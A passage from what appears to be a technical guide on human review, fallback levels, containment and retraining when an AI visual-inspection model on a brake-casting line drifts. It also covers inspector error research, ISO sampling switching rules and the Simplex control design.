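| Speed | Immediate, once someone has found the new uncertainty | At 5% sampling, 19 defective units escape on average before it tightens | Often too late for the next wafer; hours or days for a medicine |
| Independence from the model | Low, because the model still supplies the estimate | High, if the inspection uses a different method | High for the result, but the model's own data may decide which units to measure |
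| Drift it can catch | Larger random errors | More defects of a kind the inspection can detect | Bias and changed relationships, in the units measured |
| Main gap | Bias, and defects that nobody measures | Defects the inspection can't detect | Units that look familiar and go unmeasured |

For the new alloy, the brake plant should start with real measurements, because only they can show which of the other two checks would help. Measuring ten castings on the coordinate measuring machine would reveal any large bias in the hole diameters, and a wider guard band would waste good castings until the plant corrected that bias. To look for hidden pores, the plant could X-ray accepted castings at the higher rate of one in 20. If 20 porous castings an hour were getting past the camera, the X-ray would find about one an hour, provided whoever reads the images can recognise a pore in the coarser grain.

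## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Every casting that the fallback sends to a reviewer depends on human judgment, as do the X-ray images. Passing a case to a person (escalation) makes sense only if people do better on those cases than the model would.

Suppose a plant escalates 1,000 parts, 50 of them defective, to a reviewer who catches 80% of defective parts and wrongly rejects 4% of good ones. She lets 10 defective parts through and rejects 38 good ones. The table compares her with a drifted model that classifies the same parts without review and has the same false-reject rate. As in the earlier example, an escape costs 1,000, a false reject 20 and a review 2.

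| Who decides | Defects caught | Escapes | False rejects | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 80% | 10 | 38 | 12,760 |
| Drifted model | 70% | 15 | 38 | 15,760 |
| Drifted model | 90% | 5 | 38 | 5,760 |

Review prevents five escapes if the model catches 70% of the defects, but adds five if the model catches 90%. At these costs, review is worthwhile only if the model catches less than 76%.

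These rates apply only to the escalated parts. A model that catches 95% of defects overall may catch only 70% of the defects in the parts it escalates, because those parts are the difficult ones. Some will be difficult for people too, so the reviewer's overall record is no better a guide to performance on escalated parts. Many plants don't know that record. In an opinion article about medicine manufacturing, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate.

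### How many defects inspectors catch

In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See tested 82 inspectors from US nuclear weapons sites on 140 parts with eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the 80% that See gives as the industry average, but they also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones, which would create a lot of scrap.

According to slides from partway through the project, See (2014), in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, recruited people who had been routinely inspecting parts for at least a year. They trained on the test parts, small foil tabs, until they reached 90% accuracy. They then took about a minute per tab, as the brake reviewer does per casting. Some decisions were matters of degree, since a small fold in the foil was acceptable and a larger one was not. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from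 about 10% for some kinds of defect to 90% for others, so a plant can't assume that an inspector's average accuracy applies to the kind of defect it needs to catch.

If the reviewer in the example performed like these inspectors, she would let seven or eight defective parts through and reject about 330 good ones. The total cost would be about 16,150, more than it would cost to leave the parts to the model that catches 70%.

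Sandia's Jesse Adamczyk told Buntz in 2026 that manual inspection in industry is often about 80% effective. That is an engineer's estimate, not a measurement of Sandia's ceramic inspectors, and it leaves out false rejects. It fits the research See reviewed, which goes back to the 1950s and in which error rates of 20% to 30% were common. Misses outnumbered false rejects in that research, and individual inspectors differed widely.

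Peters, Stone and colleagues report in *Better Than Hit or Miss* that training casting inspectors to scan a surface in regular rows increases the share of it they look at. Inspectors still have trouble telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones. The new alloy on the brake line makes this especially hard, because some sound castings now look pitted.

The plant can measure its reviewer's catch rate by giving her castings whose condition it already knows, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If she catches 80 of 100 known defects, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. The model's break-even rate of 76% in the example is based on her catching exactly 80%. It would be 67% if her true catch rate were 71%, and 83% if her true catch rate were 87%.

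### Why people miss rare defects

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People can miss more defects either because they have become worse at telling defective parts from good ones or because they now want more evidence before calling a part defective. Psychologists call this ability sensitivity and the amount of evidence required the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity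 showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report the largest effects. Professional searchers were affected about as much as novices. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, also found that trained screeners miss rare targets.

See's results show how much a stricter criterion can matter. In the usual model, good and defective parts each produce a normal spread of impressions, and the inspector rejects any part whose impression is beyond her criterion. Catching 85% of defects while rejecting 35% of good parts means that the two averages are about 1.42 standard deviations apart. To cut false rejects to 4%, the inspector would have to put her criterion 1.75 standard deviations above the average good part. Her catch rate would then be

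Φ(1.42 − 1.75) = Φ(−0.33) = 37%

where Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below the given value. This is only a rough figure, because it treats 82 people and eight kinds of defect as one. Still, a manager who presses reviewers to scrap less during a fallback may get many more escapes.

The plant's settings determine how rare defects are among the castings the reviewer sees. In an ordinary hour on the brake line, 4 of the 24 castings she reviews are defective, or one in six. In the example with 1,000 escalated parts, it is one in 20, and if the plant sent her every casting, it would be one in 100. As the plant escalates more castings, she has more reason to expect the next one to be sound.

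Reviewers may also be more likely to miss rare kinds of defects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who finds surface pores every day may therefore still miss a cracked casting that appears once a month.

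Results from quick searches may not apply to someone who spends a minute on each part. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many misses come from answering too fast. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among everyday objects and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
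|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

In experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed items more often when those items were rare, even when they had a key to correct their mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff had earlier doubted that rarity explains misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, because people in their experiment had often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect among expert readers of mammograms, who missed 30% of cancers in clinical work and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. An undo button is worth adding to a review screen because it costs almost nothing, but neither it nor a slower pace is likely to solve the problem.

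Boredom may partly explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. Fatigue at the end of a factory shift would add to this.

### Automation bias

The people in these experiments reached their own answers, but a reviewer who sees the model's answer may accept it without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Drapeau points out that the reviewer has to judge a finished answer, often with no reliable record of how the system reached it.

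Suppose the brake reviewer catches 80% of defects when she works alone. When she can see the model's answer, she catches 95% of the defects the model labelled "defective", but only 50% of those it labelled "good". The table uses these invented numbers to show her overall catch rate as the model gets worse.

| Escalated defects the model labels correctly | Caught with the answer shown | Caught with the answer hidden |
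|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 80% |
| 70% | 81.5% | 80% |
| 30% | 63.5% | 80% |

Showing reviewers the model's answer helps as long as the model labels more than two-thirds of these defects correctly. When a drift flag goes up, nobody knows whether the model is still that accurate, so the plant should hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own.

The manufacturer can then compare the reviewer's and the model's judgments and hold any part that either called defective. In the example with 1,000 parts and a model that catches 70% of defects, only three defects would escape if the two made unrelated mistakes, and about 74 good parts would need another look. But if the model also missed every defect that the reviewer missed, 10 would still escape, the same as without the model.

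Hiding the model's answer also takes away useful help. Sandia's software marks suspicious areas, which helps reviewers find a tiny crack in a large part. The reviewer could search the raw image first and then look at the marked version, though this takes longer. To find out whether the extra time is worthwhile, the plant could show reviewers the same known castings with and without the model's answer, including some the model gets wrong.

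### Losing the skill to inspect by hand

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators get little practice at the manual task, so their skill declines. Yet they usually have to take over in abnormal conditions, when they need more skill than in normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

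Sandia faces a version of this problem. According to Buntz, training someone to inspect the ceramic parts manually can take one to two years, while training on the new system takes about a week. This saves a lot of time as long as the system works. But Sandia still sends the most puzzling parts for manual examination, and the week of training covers the review software, not the microscope. If the last experienced inspectors leave, Sandia could need up to two years to train replacements, which is far too long to wait for a fallback.

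Regular manual practice is the obvious remedy, but ordinary output contains too few defects to provide very good practice. A brake inspector who spends four hours a month checking random castings at one a minute will see 240 castings, of which only two or three will be defective. Practice sets need a much higher share of defects, including rare ones, so the plant has to save defective parts when it finds them or make them deliberately.

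### Seeded defects

A plant can also slip known defects into reviewers' everyday work. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards that the threat was a test.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students searching for letters. In an experiment with 102 students, a target appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 extra displays with feedback raised the detection rate in the ordinary ones. It didn't matter much whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered throughout. In a smaller experiment that tracked eye movements, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked sooner at shapes resembling the seeded targets, but they didn't look at more of the display before giving up.

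This limits what seeding can do. When the students searched for two letters and all the seeded displays contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. Similarly, the 16 volunteers in Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* got better at finding knives in X-ray images, but the improvement didn't carry over to knives of other sizes. Seeding pores from the old alloy may therefore do little to help the brake reviewer find pores in the new one, and the plant can't seed a defect that nobody has seen yet.

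Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the extra displays. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated with larger shifts towards answering "no target", probably because it keeps confirming how rare the targets are. On the brake line, the reviewer should get feedback on each seeded casting, but not every time she correctly passes a sound one.

Seeding can increase false rejects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work by Wolfe's group in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. The paper also lists remedies that didn't help, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but their targets were plain letters, which are easier to tell from other items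 than a pore is from a coarse grain.

At the ratio in the experiment with 102 students, one in six of the reviewer's castings would be a seed, or 10 of the 60 she can check in an hour. If one in 20 of the other castings is defective, seeding raises the share of defects she sees from 5% to about 21%. Seeding also measures her catch rate, since she would judge 100 known defects in ten hours. The seeds need hidden marks and a count at the end of each shift, because any she misses is a defective brake part that could end up in a car.

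### Second looks, rotation and the layout of the task

If misses were random, two reviewers who each independently miss 20% of defects would together miss only 4%, or 2 of the 50 in the example. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite evidence that misses in a simple letter search are largely random. Missing a target once tended not to change the chance of missing it again in the same display.

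See tested a reduced form of second inspection on the foil tabs, in which a second inspector checked only the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. Her early slides suggested that this might improve accuracy, but in the final results it was neither effective nor efficient. It has the same weakness as a model's confidence cut-off, because mistakes made with high confidence are never rechecked. The type of task may also matter. Whether a letter is present is a clear-cut question, but two inspectors who are both unsure how large a fold is acceptable may well make the same mistake.

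Clearer standards may help more than a second inspector. At one weapons plant, See observed inspectors comparing parts directly with reference standards, looking for one kind of defect at a time and taking breaks. In a later experiment, reported in *Demonstrating the Value of Human Factors for Process Design*, See had 24 Sandia employees do a simple inspection task. Those whose process followed such principles were more accurate and reported less workload than those whose process ignored them. Because the experiment compared whole processes, it doesn't show how much any single change contributed.

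Rotating reviewers is a reasonable response to wandering attention. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Judging a casting every minute is more active, so half an hour is a cautious starting point. The plant can use seeded castings to check when each reviewer's catch rate starts to fall and rotate reviewers before then.

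### When the reviewer has only the model's image

None of these remedies helps if the reviewer lacks the evidence she needs. Suppose a smeared lens makes 1,000 castings look the same in the images, and 20 of them are porous. A reviewer who has only the images can accept all 1,000, reject all 1,000 or guess. If she accepts them, her sign-off adds no information about the castings.

A person can still improve on the model when a defect is visible but the model misclassifies it. For example, the model may have learned from the old alloy that a bright surface is a good one, while a reviewer who knows that the supplier has changed can look for dark spots in the bright metal. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues similarly argue that, with their shaver inspection system, rare cases may need experienced operators' knowledge of context.

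An engineer can find out which situation applies in about an hour. She has the reviewer judge 30 of the held castings on the screen, then again by hand under a movable lamp, and she X-rays all 30 to get the right answers. If the reviewer does much better by hand, the image is the problem and the reviewer should stop working from the screen.

The useful extra evidence depends on the fault:

| Fault | The same photograph | The casting in hand | Another test |
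|---|---|---|---|
| Pore hidden by glare | Little or no help | Often visible when tilted under a lamp | X-ray |
| Pore below the surface | No help | No help | X-ray or ultrasound |
| Brittle metal after faulty heat treatment | No help | No help | Hardness test, or breaking a sample |
| Hole that looks too small because of glare | Misleading | A gauge gives the size | Coordinate measuring machine |

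Handling the part is the cheapest of these checks, and it is enough for many surface defects.

### Learned deferral

A confidence cut-off considers only how likely the model is to be wrong. Learned deferral also estimates how likely the person is to be wrong, and sends her the cases where her judgment is worth the cost. Engineers fit it to past cases for which they have the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the truth. With a single error cost of 100 and a review cost of 2, as in the example of Chow's rule, the software compares

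Cost of leaving it to the model = 100 × the model's chance of error

Cost of review = 2 + 100 × the reviewer's chance of error

| Casting | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Cost: model | Cost: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pore near an edge | 10% | 4% | 10 | 6 |
| Faint surface fold | 10% | 15% | 10 | 17 |
| New alloy, as estimated from old data | 1% | 3% | 1 | 5 |
| New alloy, in reality | 40% | 25% | 40 | 27 |

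The model's confidence is equally low for the pore and the fold, so a cut-off based only on confidence would treat them alike. Learned deferral sends the pore to the reviewer and leaves the fold to the model. The potential gain is large if people's accuracy varies as much between kinds of defect as it did in See's preliminary results.

The method fails on the new alloy because the software has no record of how well the model or the reviewer judges such castings. It applies its estimates from the old alloy and leaves the new castings to the model, although review would now be cheaper. Collecting new records takes time, since someone has to establish whether each casting is actually defective, and the records may not suit a different reviewer. Even one reviewer's record can go out of date, because See's survey of earlier research found that defect detection isn't stable over time. A plant can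 use learned deferral for familiar inputs but should send unfamiliar ones straight to whichever test gives independent evidence.

The position of the deferral step also affects what reviewers can catch. In the system that Sapoutzoglou and colleagues propose, an anomaly detector examines each shaver first and accepts any that look normal. Only flagged shavers go on to the classifier, which estimates its uncertainty and can send doubtful ones to a person. A defect that the detector misses never reaches a reviewer, however good the deferral is. The researchers have tested the classifier on 24 real images, but not yet the complete system or the people who would review its doubtful cases.

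### An escalation procedure for the brake line

The reviewer should have the casting, a movable lamp, the raw photograph and a set of reference castings from the new alloy, some sound and some defective. The screen should show the reason for the hold, such as an unfamiliar surface, but not the model's answer, and should ask about one kind of defect at a time. After she records her decision, she sees the model's answer and can correct a mistake. The software keeps both entries so that the plant can tell how often she changes her decision after seeing the model's answer.

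The reviewer has an average of one minute per casting, and nobody should penalise her for taking three minutes over a difficult one. During the fallback, the plant should plan for 50 production castings an hour, because the other 10 she reviews are seeds. If more than 50 arrive, the plant has a capacity problem, which it should not solve by letting her speed up until the queue clears.

She also needs a test on the new alloy before her decisions count. Drapeau argues that a company should qualify a reviewer for a particular system, version and use, and should reassess her when any of them changes. He also wants the test to cover specific known failures instead of general awareness of AI. If she catches 14 out of 14 defective castings, the plant can be 95% confident that her catch rate is above 80%. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of defective castings would fail this test about half the time.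 If the X-ray finds one porous casting an hour, gathering 14 takes 14 hours. Until then, someone should X-ray the castings she wants to accept, as far as capacity allows.

The reviewer should have the authority to reject a casting without asking anyone and to answer "can't tell" without defending it. If she finds two castings with the same unfamiliar fault within an hour, she should be able to suspend automatic acceptance, because the model may be passing others like them that never reach her.

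When the reviewer marks a casting "can't tell", it goes to a named quality engineer on the same shift and stays locked away until the engineer decides. If the engineer can't decide either, the plant scraps it. If the reviewer is unsure about 5% of the 50 production castings she checks each hour, two or three an hour will need a CT scan. Each scan takes 20 to 60 minutes, so one scanner can keep up only if most scans take close to 20 minutes.

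## Switching the fallback on, containing suspect product and switching back

When the brake reviewer finds two castings with the same unfamiliar fault, she can suspend automatic acceptance. The plant should decide beforehand how the line will run without it, what to do with the castings already accepted, and when to rely on the model again. The line makes 20 castings a minute, so a ten-minute discussion would add 200 doubtful castings.

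### Five operating levels

A fallback level is one of the defined operating states between normal automation and a stop. This is one possible set of levels for the brake line.

| Level | When the plant enters it | Who may order it | What happens to the castings | When the plant leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | It has met the exit conditions of a stricter level | Quality engineer | The model decides 98%, and the plant X-rays one accepted casting in 200 | A drift flag goes up |
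| Raised cut-off | A drift flag goes up | The software, or anyone on the shift | The cut-off rises to 0.97, and the plant X-rays one accepted casting in 20 | An engineer has found and dealt with the cause, and five hours of X-rays in a row show no missed defect |
| Full inspection | An X-ray shows a defect that the model accepted, or the holding rack fills up | Reviewer or shift manager | An X-ray or a person holding the casting decides, and the line slows to match | The repaired or retrained model has passed its retest |
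| Quarantine | Nobody can tell whether castings already made are sound | Reviewer or shift manager | They go into locked storage | The plant has inspected or scrapped every one |
| Stop | Storage is full, someone is in danger, or the plant can't inspect what it makes | Anyone on the shift | The line makes nothing, and suspect castings stay locked up | The quality engineer and the plant manager both sign |

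Quarantine applies to castings and the other levels apply to the line, so the plant can hold one batch while it goes on making another. People near the line can tighten the checks without asking, since doing so by mistake wastes only a few hours of work. Only the quality engineer can relax them, because a mistake there can put porous brake castings in cars.

CISA similarly recommends that industrial control operators set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems and keep a record of a known good state to return to.

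### The first two hours of an episode

At 08:00 the brake plant starts feeding the new supplier's ingots into a furnace that still holds old metal. At first the castings get only slightly brighter, a shift of one standard deviation on the CUSUM chart, which tracks averages of 100 castings. The chart takes 52 minutes on average to flag a shift of that size, and in this example it flags it at 08:52.

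The software immediately raises the cut-off and the X-ray rate and blocks every casting made since 08:00 from moving to the next station. It can do this without waiting for a person because all three steps are easy to undo.

The quality engineer then checks whether the camera or the castings have changed. She keeps 30 reference castings of the old alloy, half of them with known defects, and runs them past the camera, which takes 90 seconds. If their images were brighter than before, she would suspect the lamp or the camera. The images look the same, so the production castings must have changed.

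At 09:52 an X-ray shows a pore in a casting that the model scored 0.99 for "good". In an ordinary hour the model accepts one defective casting, and X-raying one in 20 gives a 5% chance of finding it. If the new alloy's surface hid pores from the model, and the model accepted 20 porous castings an hour as a result, the chance of finding at least one would be 64%. The discovery is about 13 times as likely in that case, so the shift manager ends automatic acceptance.

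Full inspection would limit the line to 60 castings an hour, the most the plant can X-ray. It would also tie up the X-ray machine, so nobody could examine the 2,240 castings made since 08:00. Instead, she stops the line for six hours while a spare furnace melts leftover ingots of the old alloy. Going back to the familiar input is often the quickest way to end an episode, but it only works if the plant still has some.

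### Look-back and traceability

Look-back means re-examining product accepted between the start of drift and the flag. At 1,200 castings an hour, a 52-minute delay leaves about 1,040 suspect castings. The hour at the raised cut-off adds another 1,200, because the X-ray showed that the model was still accepting porous castings.

Finding out when the drift started is the hard part. The delay of 52 minutes is an average, so a plant that always looked back 52 minutes would often not look back far enough. A better estimate is the last time the CUSUM chart's running total was zero. In the earlier example of the brighter lamp, the upper sum was last at zero for sample 2, and the technician had changed the lamp just before sample 3. But the total can return to zero by chance after a small shift has begun, so the true start may be earlier. In this case the furnace log is better evidence, because it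 records when the first new ingots went in.

The plant then has to find the castings. If each one carries a code that links it to its image, its melt and the time, the plant can pull out exactly 1,040. If it labels only pallets of 400, the same castings occupy three or four pallets, so it has to hold 1,200 or 1,600. If it records only the date and the eight-hour work shift, it has to hold 9,600. The records should also show whether the model or a person accepted each casting, because this problem casts doubt only on the model's decisions. CISA advises companies to log an AI system's decisions under a different identity from any human user's.

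Car makers and their suppliers already plan for containment in their control plans, which list each characteristic of a part, how to check it and how often, and a reaction plan for when the check fails. IATF 16949, the industry's quality standard, requires reaction plans to include containing the product and inspecting all of it where appropriate. These plans usually start from a failed measurement, such as an oversized hole. A drift flag may appear before anyone has found a bad part, so an operator could easily see no reason to hold anything. The brake plant's reaction plan should therefore treat the flag itself as a reason to block castings, and should name the person who locks them up and the person who can release them.

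### Why leaving should be harder than entering

The line restarts on the old alloy at 16:00, at the raised cut-off. To decide when to relax the checks, the plant can borrow from a much older set of rules. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization, is the third edition of ISO 2859-1, a standard for deciding from a sample whether to accept a whole lot. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces it to a US military standard, MIL-STD 105. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts when an inspector changes from one level of strictness to another:

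- If two lots fail within five or fewer consecutive lots, inspection goes from normal to tightened, which makes lots harder to accept.
- If five lots in a row pass, it goes back to normal.
- If five lots fail during tightened inspection, sampling stops.

A producer with a good record can also qualify for reduced inspection, which ends if a single lot fails. The main changes ISO lists for the 2026 edition do not affect these rules and mostly concern skip-lot inspection, which allows some lots from proven producers to be accepted without a check. Vandenbemden reports that ISO's editors introduced errors into the approved draft, so a plant should look for corrections before copying a rule from the published text.

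Under the ISO rules, tightened inspection starts after two bad lots and ends after five good ones in a row. The next table shows why this difference matters. Each hour's output on the brake line is treated here as a lot. The plant X-rays 60 accepted castings from each lot, and the lot fails if any of them is defective. For an invented run of 20 lots, the table compares the ISO rules with a simpler rule that tightens inspection after any fail and relaxes it after any pass. P is a pass, F a fail, N normal inspection and T tightened inspection.

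| | Lots 1–5 | Lots 6–10 | Lots 11–15 | Lots 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | P F P P F | P F P P P | F P P P P | P F P P P |
| Simple rule | N N T N N | T N T N N | N T N N N | N N T N N |
| ISO rules | N N N N N | T T T T T | T T T T T | T N N N N |

The simple rule changes the level ten times, compared with twice under the ISO rules. Lots 7 and 11 fail soon after the trouble starts, and under the simple rule the line is back at the normal level both times.

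The long-run averages show the same switching back and forth. These figures are calculated on the assumption that tightening doesn't change how many defects the model misses, and they don't include the rule for stopping.

| Missed defects an hour | Lots that fail | Switches per 100 lots, simple rule | Switches per 100 lots, ISO rules | Time at normal, simple rule | Time at normal, ISO rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
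| 1 | 5% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 96% |
| 7 | 30% | 42 | 8.2 | 70% | 32% |
| 20 | 64% | 46 | 0.8 | 36% | 1% |

With 20 missed defects an hour, the simple rule leaves the line in normal operation more than a third of the time, because a pass is much weaker evidence than a fail. An ordinary hour fails only 5% of the time, but an hour with 20 porous castings passes 36% of the time. Five such hours would all pass only 0.6% of the time.

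The stopping rule prevents a plant from relying on tightened inspection indefinitely while a problem continues. With one missed defect an hour, a period of tightened inspection ends in a stop less than 0.1% of the time. This rises to 40% with seven missed defects an hour and 97% with 20. The final draft of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* similarly notes that tightened inspection will very likely end in a stop unless the producer improves the process.

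The ISO rule for switching to stricter checks is too slow for brakes. If the model misses 20 defects an hour, two failed lots within five take about three hours to appear, and by then the model has accepted roughly 60 porous castings. The brake plant therefore acts on a single failed lot, which causes more false alarms. If the plant X-rayed 60 castings every hour, tightened after one fail and relaxed after five passes, an ordinary line would spend 23% of its time at the stricter level.

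The rules also need a long series of lots from one process. Part 2 of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers isolated lots and short series, where switching rules don't apply. It adds that many plants don't use switching rules even where they could. A medicine maker that produces one batch a month would need five months to produce five good ones, so it needs stronger evidence from each batch.

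The ISO draft gives these decisions to a "responsible authority", which can be the producer, the customer or an independent body. A written agreement can divide the duties between them. A car maker could use such an agreement to require its own signature before the brake line restarts.

### Why held castings can't show that acceptance is safe

In the example, no defects are missed between 16:00 and 21:00, and the line returns to normal on the old alloy, which is reasonable because the model's original tests covered that alloy. For the new alloy, 300 clean X-rays would support only the claim that the error rate is below 1%, which is far too loose a limit for brakes.

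The reviewer's records can't fill the gap, because the porous castings that score 0.99 never reach her. Even if she judged every held casting correctly, her results would look the same whether or not those porous castings existed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the process that produces the decisions also determines which right answers anyone learns. Retraining the model on her decisions would repeat the mistake, since they include no examples of the pores it misses.

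The plant therefore has to check accepted castings at random. Software should pick them after the model has accepted them, and whoever reads the X-rays shouldn't see the scores. The same binomial bound that tests a confidence cut-off gives the number n of accepted castings, all without an error, that would support an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Checking about 3,000 castings takes 50 hours at 60 X-rays an hour, or three weeks at the normal six an hour. If the X-rays detect only 80% of the pores, a clean result supports a limit of 0.125% instead. It supports no limit on brittle castings, because they look sound in an X-ray.

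This test is hard to pass even when the line is running normally. In an ordinary hour, one of the 1,163 castings that the model accepts is defective, a rate of 0.086%. At that rate, the line would get through 2,995 castings without an error only 8% of the time. A plant that required this test before returning to normal would rarely return, or would repeat the test until it passed by chance.

The plant has two valid alternatives. It can require a better model than the old one, since a model that misses one defect in 10,000 accepted castings would pass 74% of the time. It can also accept a looser limit and allow for a few errors. It would need about 5,260 X-rays to support a rate below 0.2% with up to five errors, and a line as good as the old one would pass 70% of the time. The plant has to fix the numbers before it starts, because it no longer has 95% confidence if it keeps adding castings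 until the result looks good enough.

### Repairing, recalibrating and retraining

The right way to restore the model depends on what has changed.

| Response | When it fits | Retest before return | Time on the brake line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the sensor | The reference castings look different on camera | The reference castings get their old scores again, and the drift chart returns to its old average | Minutes, plus the repair |
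| Recalibrate | The castings have changed, but wrong answers still score lower than right ones | Fit the new cut-off on one set of X-rayed castings, test it on another, then audit accepted castings at random | Days |
| Retrain | The castings have changed, and wrong answers score as high as right ones | The same tests, plus the original test images and new limits for the drift chart | Days or weeks |

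Repair is the quickest option because it restores the conditions in which the plant tested the model. After wiping the lens, the plant still needs a look-back at the castings that went past while it was dirty.

Porous and sound castings in the new alloy both score 0.99, so recalibration can't separate them and the plant has to retrain the model. The original test images matter because the plant still makes the old castings, and a model can get worse at those while it learns new ones.

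A fourth option is to reset the drift chart so that the new brightness counts as normal, but this clears the flag at once without changing the model's accuracy. The chart should get a new average only after the model has passed its retest.

The brake plant's look-back helps with retraining because the plant X-rays all 2,240 suspect castings whatever their scores, which avoids selective labels. About 20 of them might have hidden pores, and the engineer can split these evenly between training and testing. Even if the new model caught all ten test castings, the plant could be 95% confident only that it catches more than 74% of such castings, so it would help to make additional porous castings on purpose.

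The rest of the episode might go like this.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:52 | The line stops. The X-ray machine works through 360 suspect castings during the six-hour wait |
| Day 1, 16:00 | The line restarts on the old alloy at the raised cut-off |
| Day 1, 21:00 | Five clean hours return it to normal, which leaves 54 X-rays an hour for the other 1,880 suspect castings |
| Day 3, 08:00 | The look-back ends, and the engineer starts retraining |
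| Day 5, 08:00 | Trial runs of the new alloy begin, from several melts. All the trial castings go into quarantine |
| Day 9 | The plant has X-rayed 5,260 castings that the new model accepted, and found no more than five errors |
| Day 9 | The new alloy goes into production at the raised cut-off, and five clean hours return the line to normal |

The trial castings come to about 4.5 hours of production, but X-raying the accepted ones takes four days. Using several melts makes one unusually good melt less likely to determine the result. Throughout the audit, the plant records the new model's decisions without acting on them. If the trial fails, the old alloy and the old model are still running, and the engineer can try again with a new set of castings.

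### The Simplex design for fast control

An overheating furnace can't wait for human review the way a quarantined casting can. When a model controls a process too quickly for people to review its decisions, the fallback has to be another controller. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design for this, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and software that monitors the process and switches between the two.

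The switch has to come before the process leaves its safe region, while the simple controller can still bring it back. Suppose the brake plant's furnace must never exceed 760°C. The software checks the temperature every minute, and in that minute the AI controller could raise it by at most 4°C. When the simple controller cuts the power, heat already stored in the furnace can raise the temperature by another 10°C. The thermometer may read up to 2°C too low. Then

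Switching temperature = 760 − 10 − 4 − 2 = 744°C

The simple controller takes over at any reading of 744°C or more. If the reading is just below that, the true temperature could be almost 746°C. The AI could add 4°C before the next check and the stored heat could add another 10°C, bringing the furnace to almost 760°C, which is still within its limit.

Most processes have several variables that affect one another, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Engineers then look for a single function of all of them, V, that keeps falling whenever the simple controller is in charge. (Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov function.) They also find a value c such that every state with V below c is within the physical limits. From any of those states, the simple controller can keep the process safe, so the software switches when

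V now + the largest rise possible before the next check ≥ c

In this design, the software switches to the fallback based on where the process is heading, so it doesn't need to detect drift. It switches whether the cause is an unfamiliar input, a bad update or a programming error. That makes it much more robust than a confidence cut-off, which fails when the model is confidently wrong.

The switch to the fallback depends on the thermometer and on the calculation of the safe region. If the thermometer drifts 20°C low, the software will leave the AI in control until the furnace is well over its limit. If scale builds up and the furnace holds more heat than before, a 10°C margin will be too small. A second thermometer of a different type would help with drift. CISA mentions alternative sensor readings as one way to involve a person when AI is changing control logic.

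The simple controller also protects the furnace but not necessarily the castings. It may hold a temperature that is safe but makes the metal porous, so the plant should quarantine castings made around the time of the switch. Like an inspection level, the control system can also switch back and forth repeatedly. If it returned to the AI as soon as the temperature fell below 744°C, the AI might push the temperature straight back up. The plant could require an hour below 735°C and an engineer's approval before switching back.

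### The Yokogawa and JSR trial

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, is a public example of AI controlling a real process. ENEOS Materials now owns the plant, which used to belong to JSR Corporation. One of the plant's distillation columns separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers couldn't handle sudden changes in the weather, so operators worked two key valves by hand.

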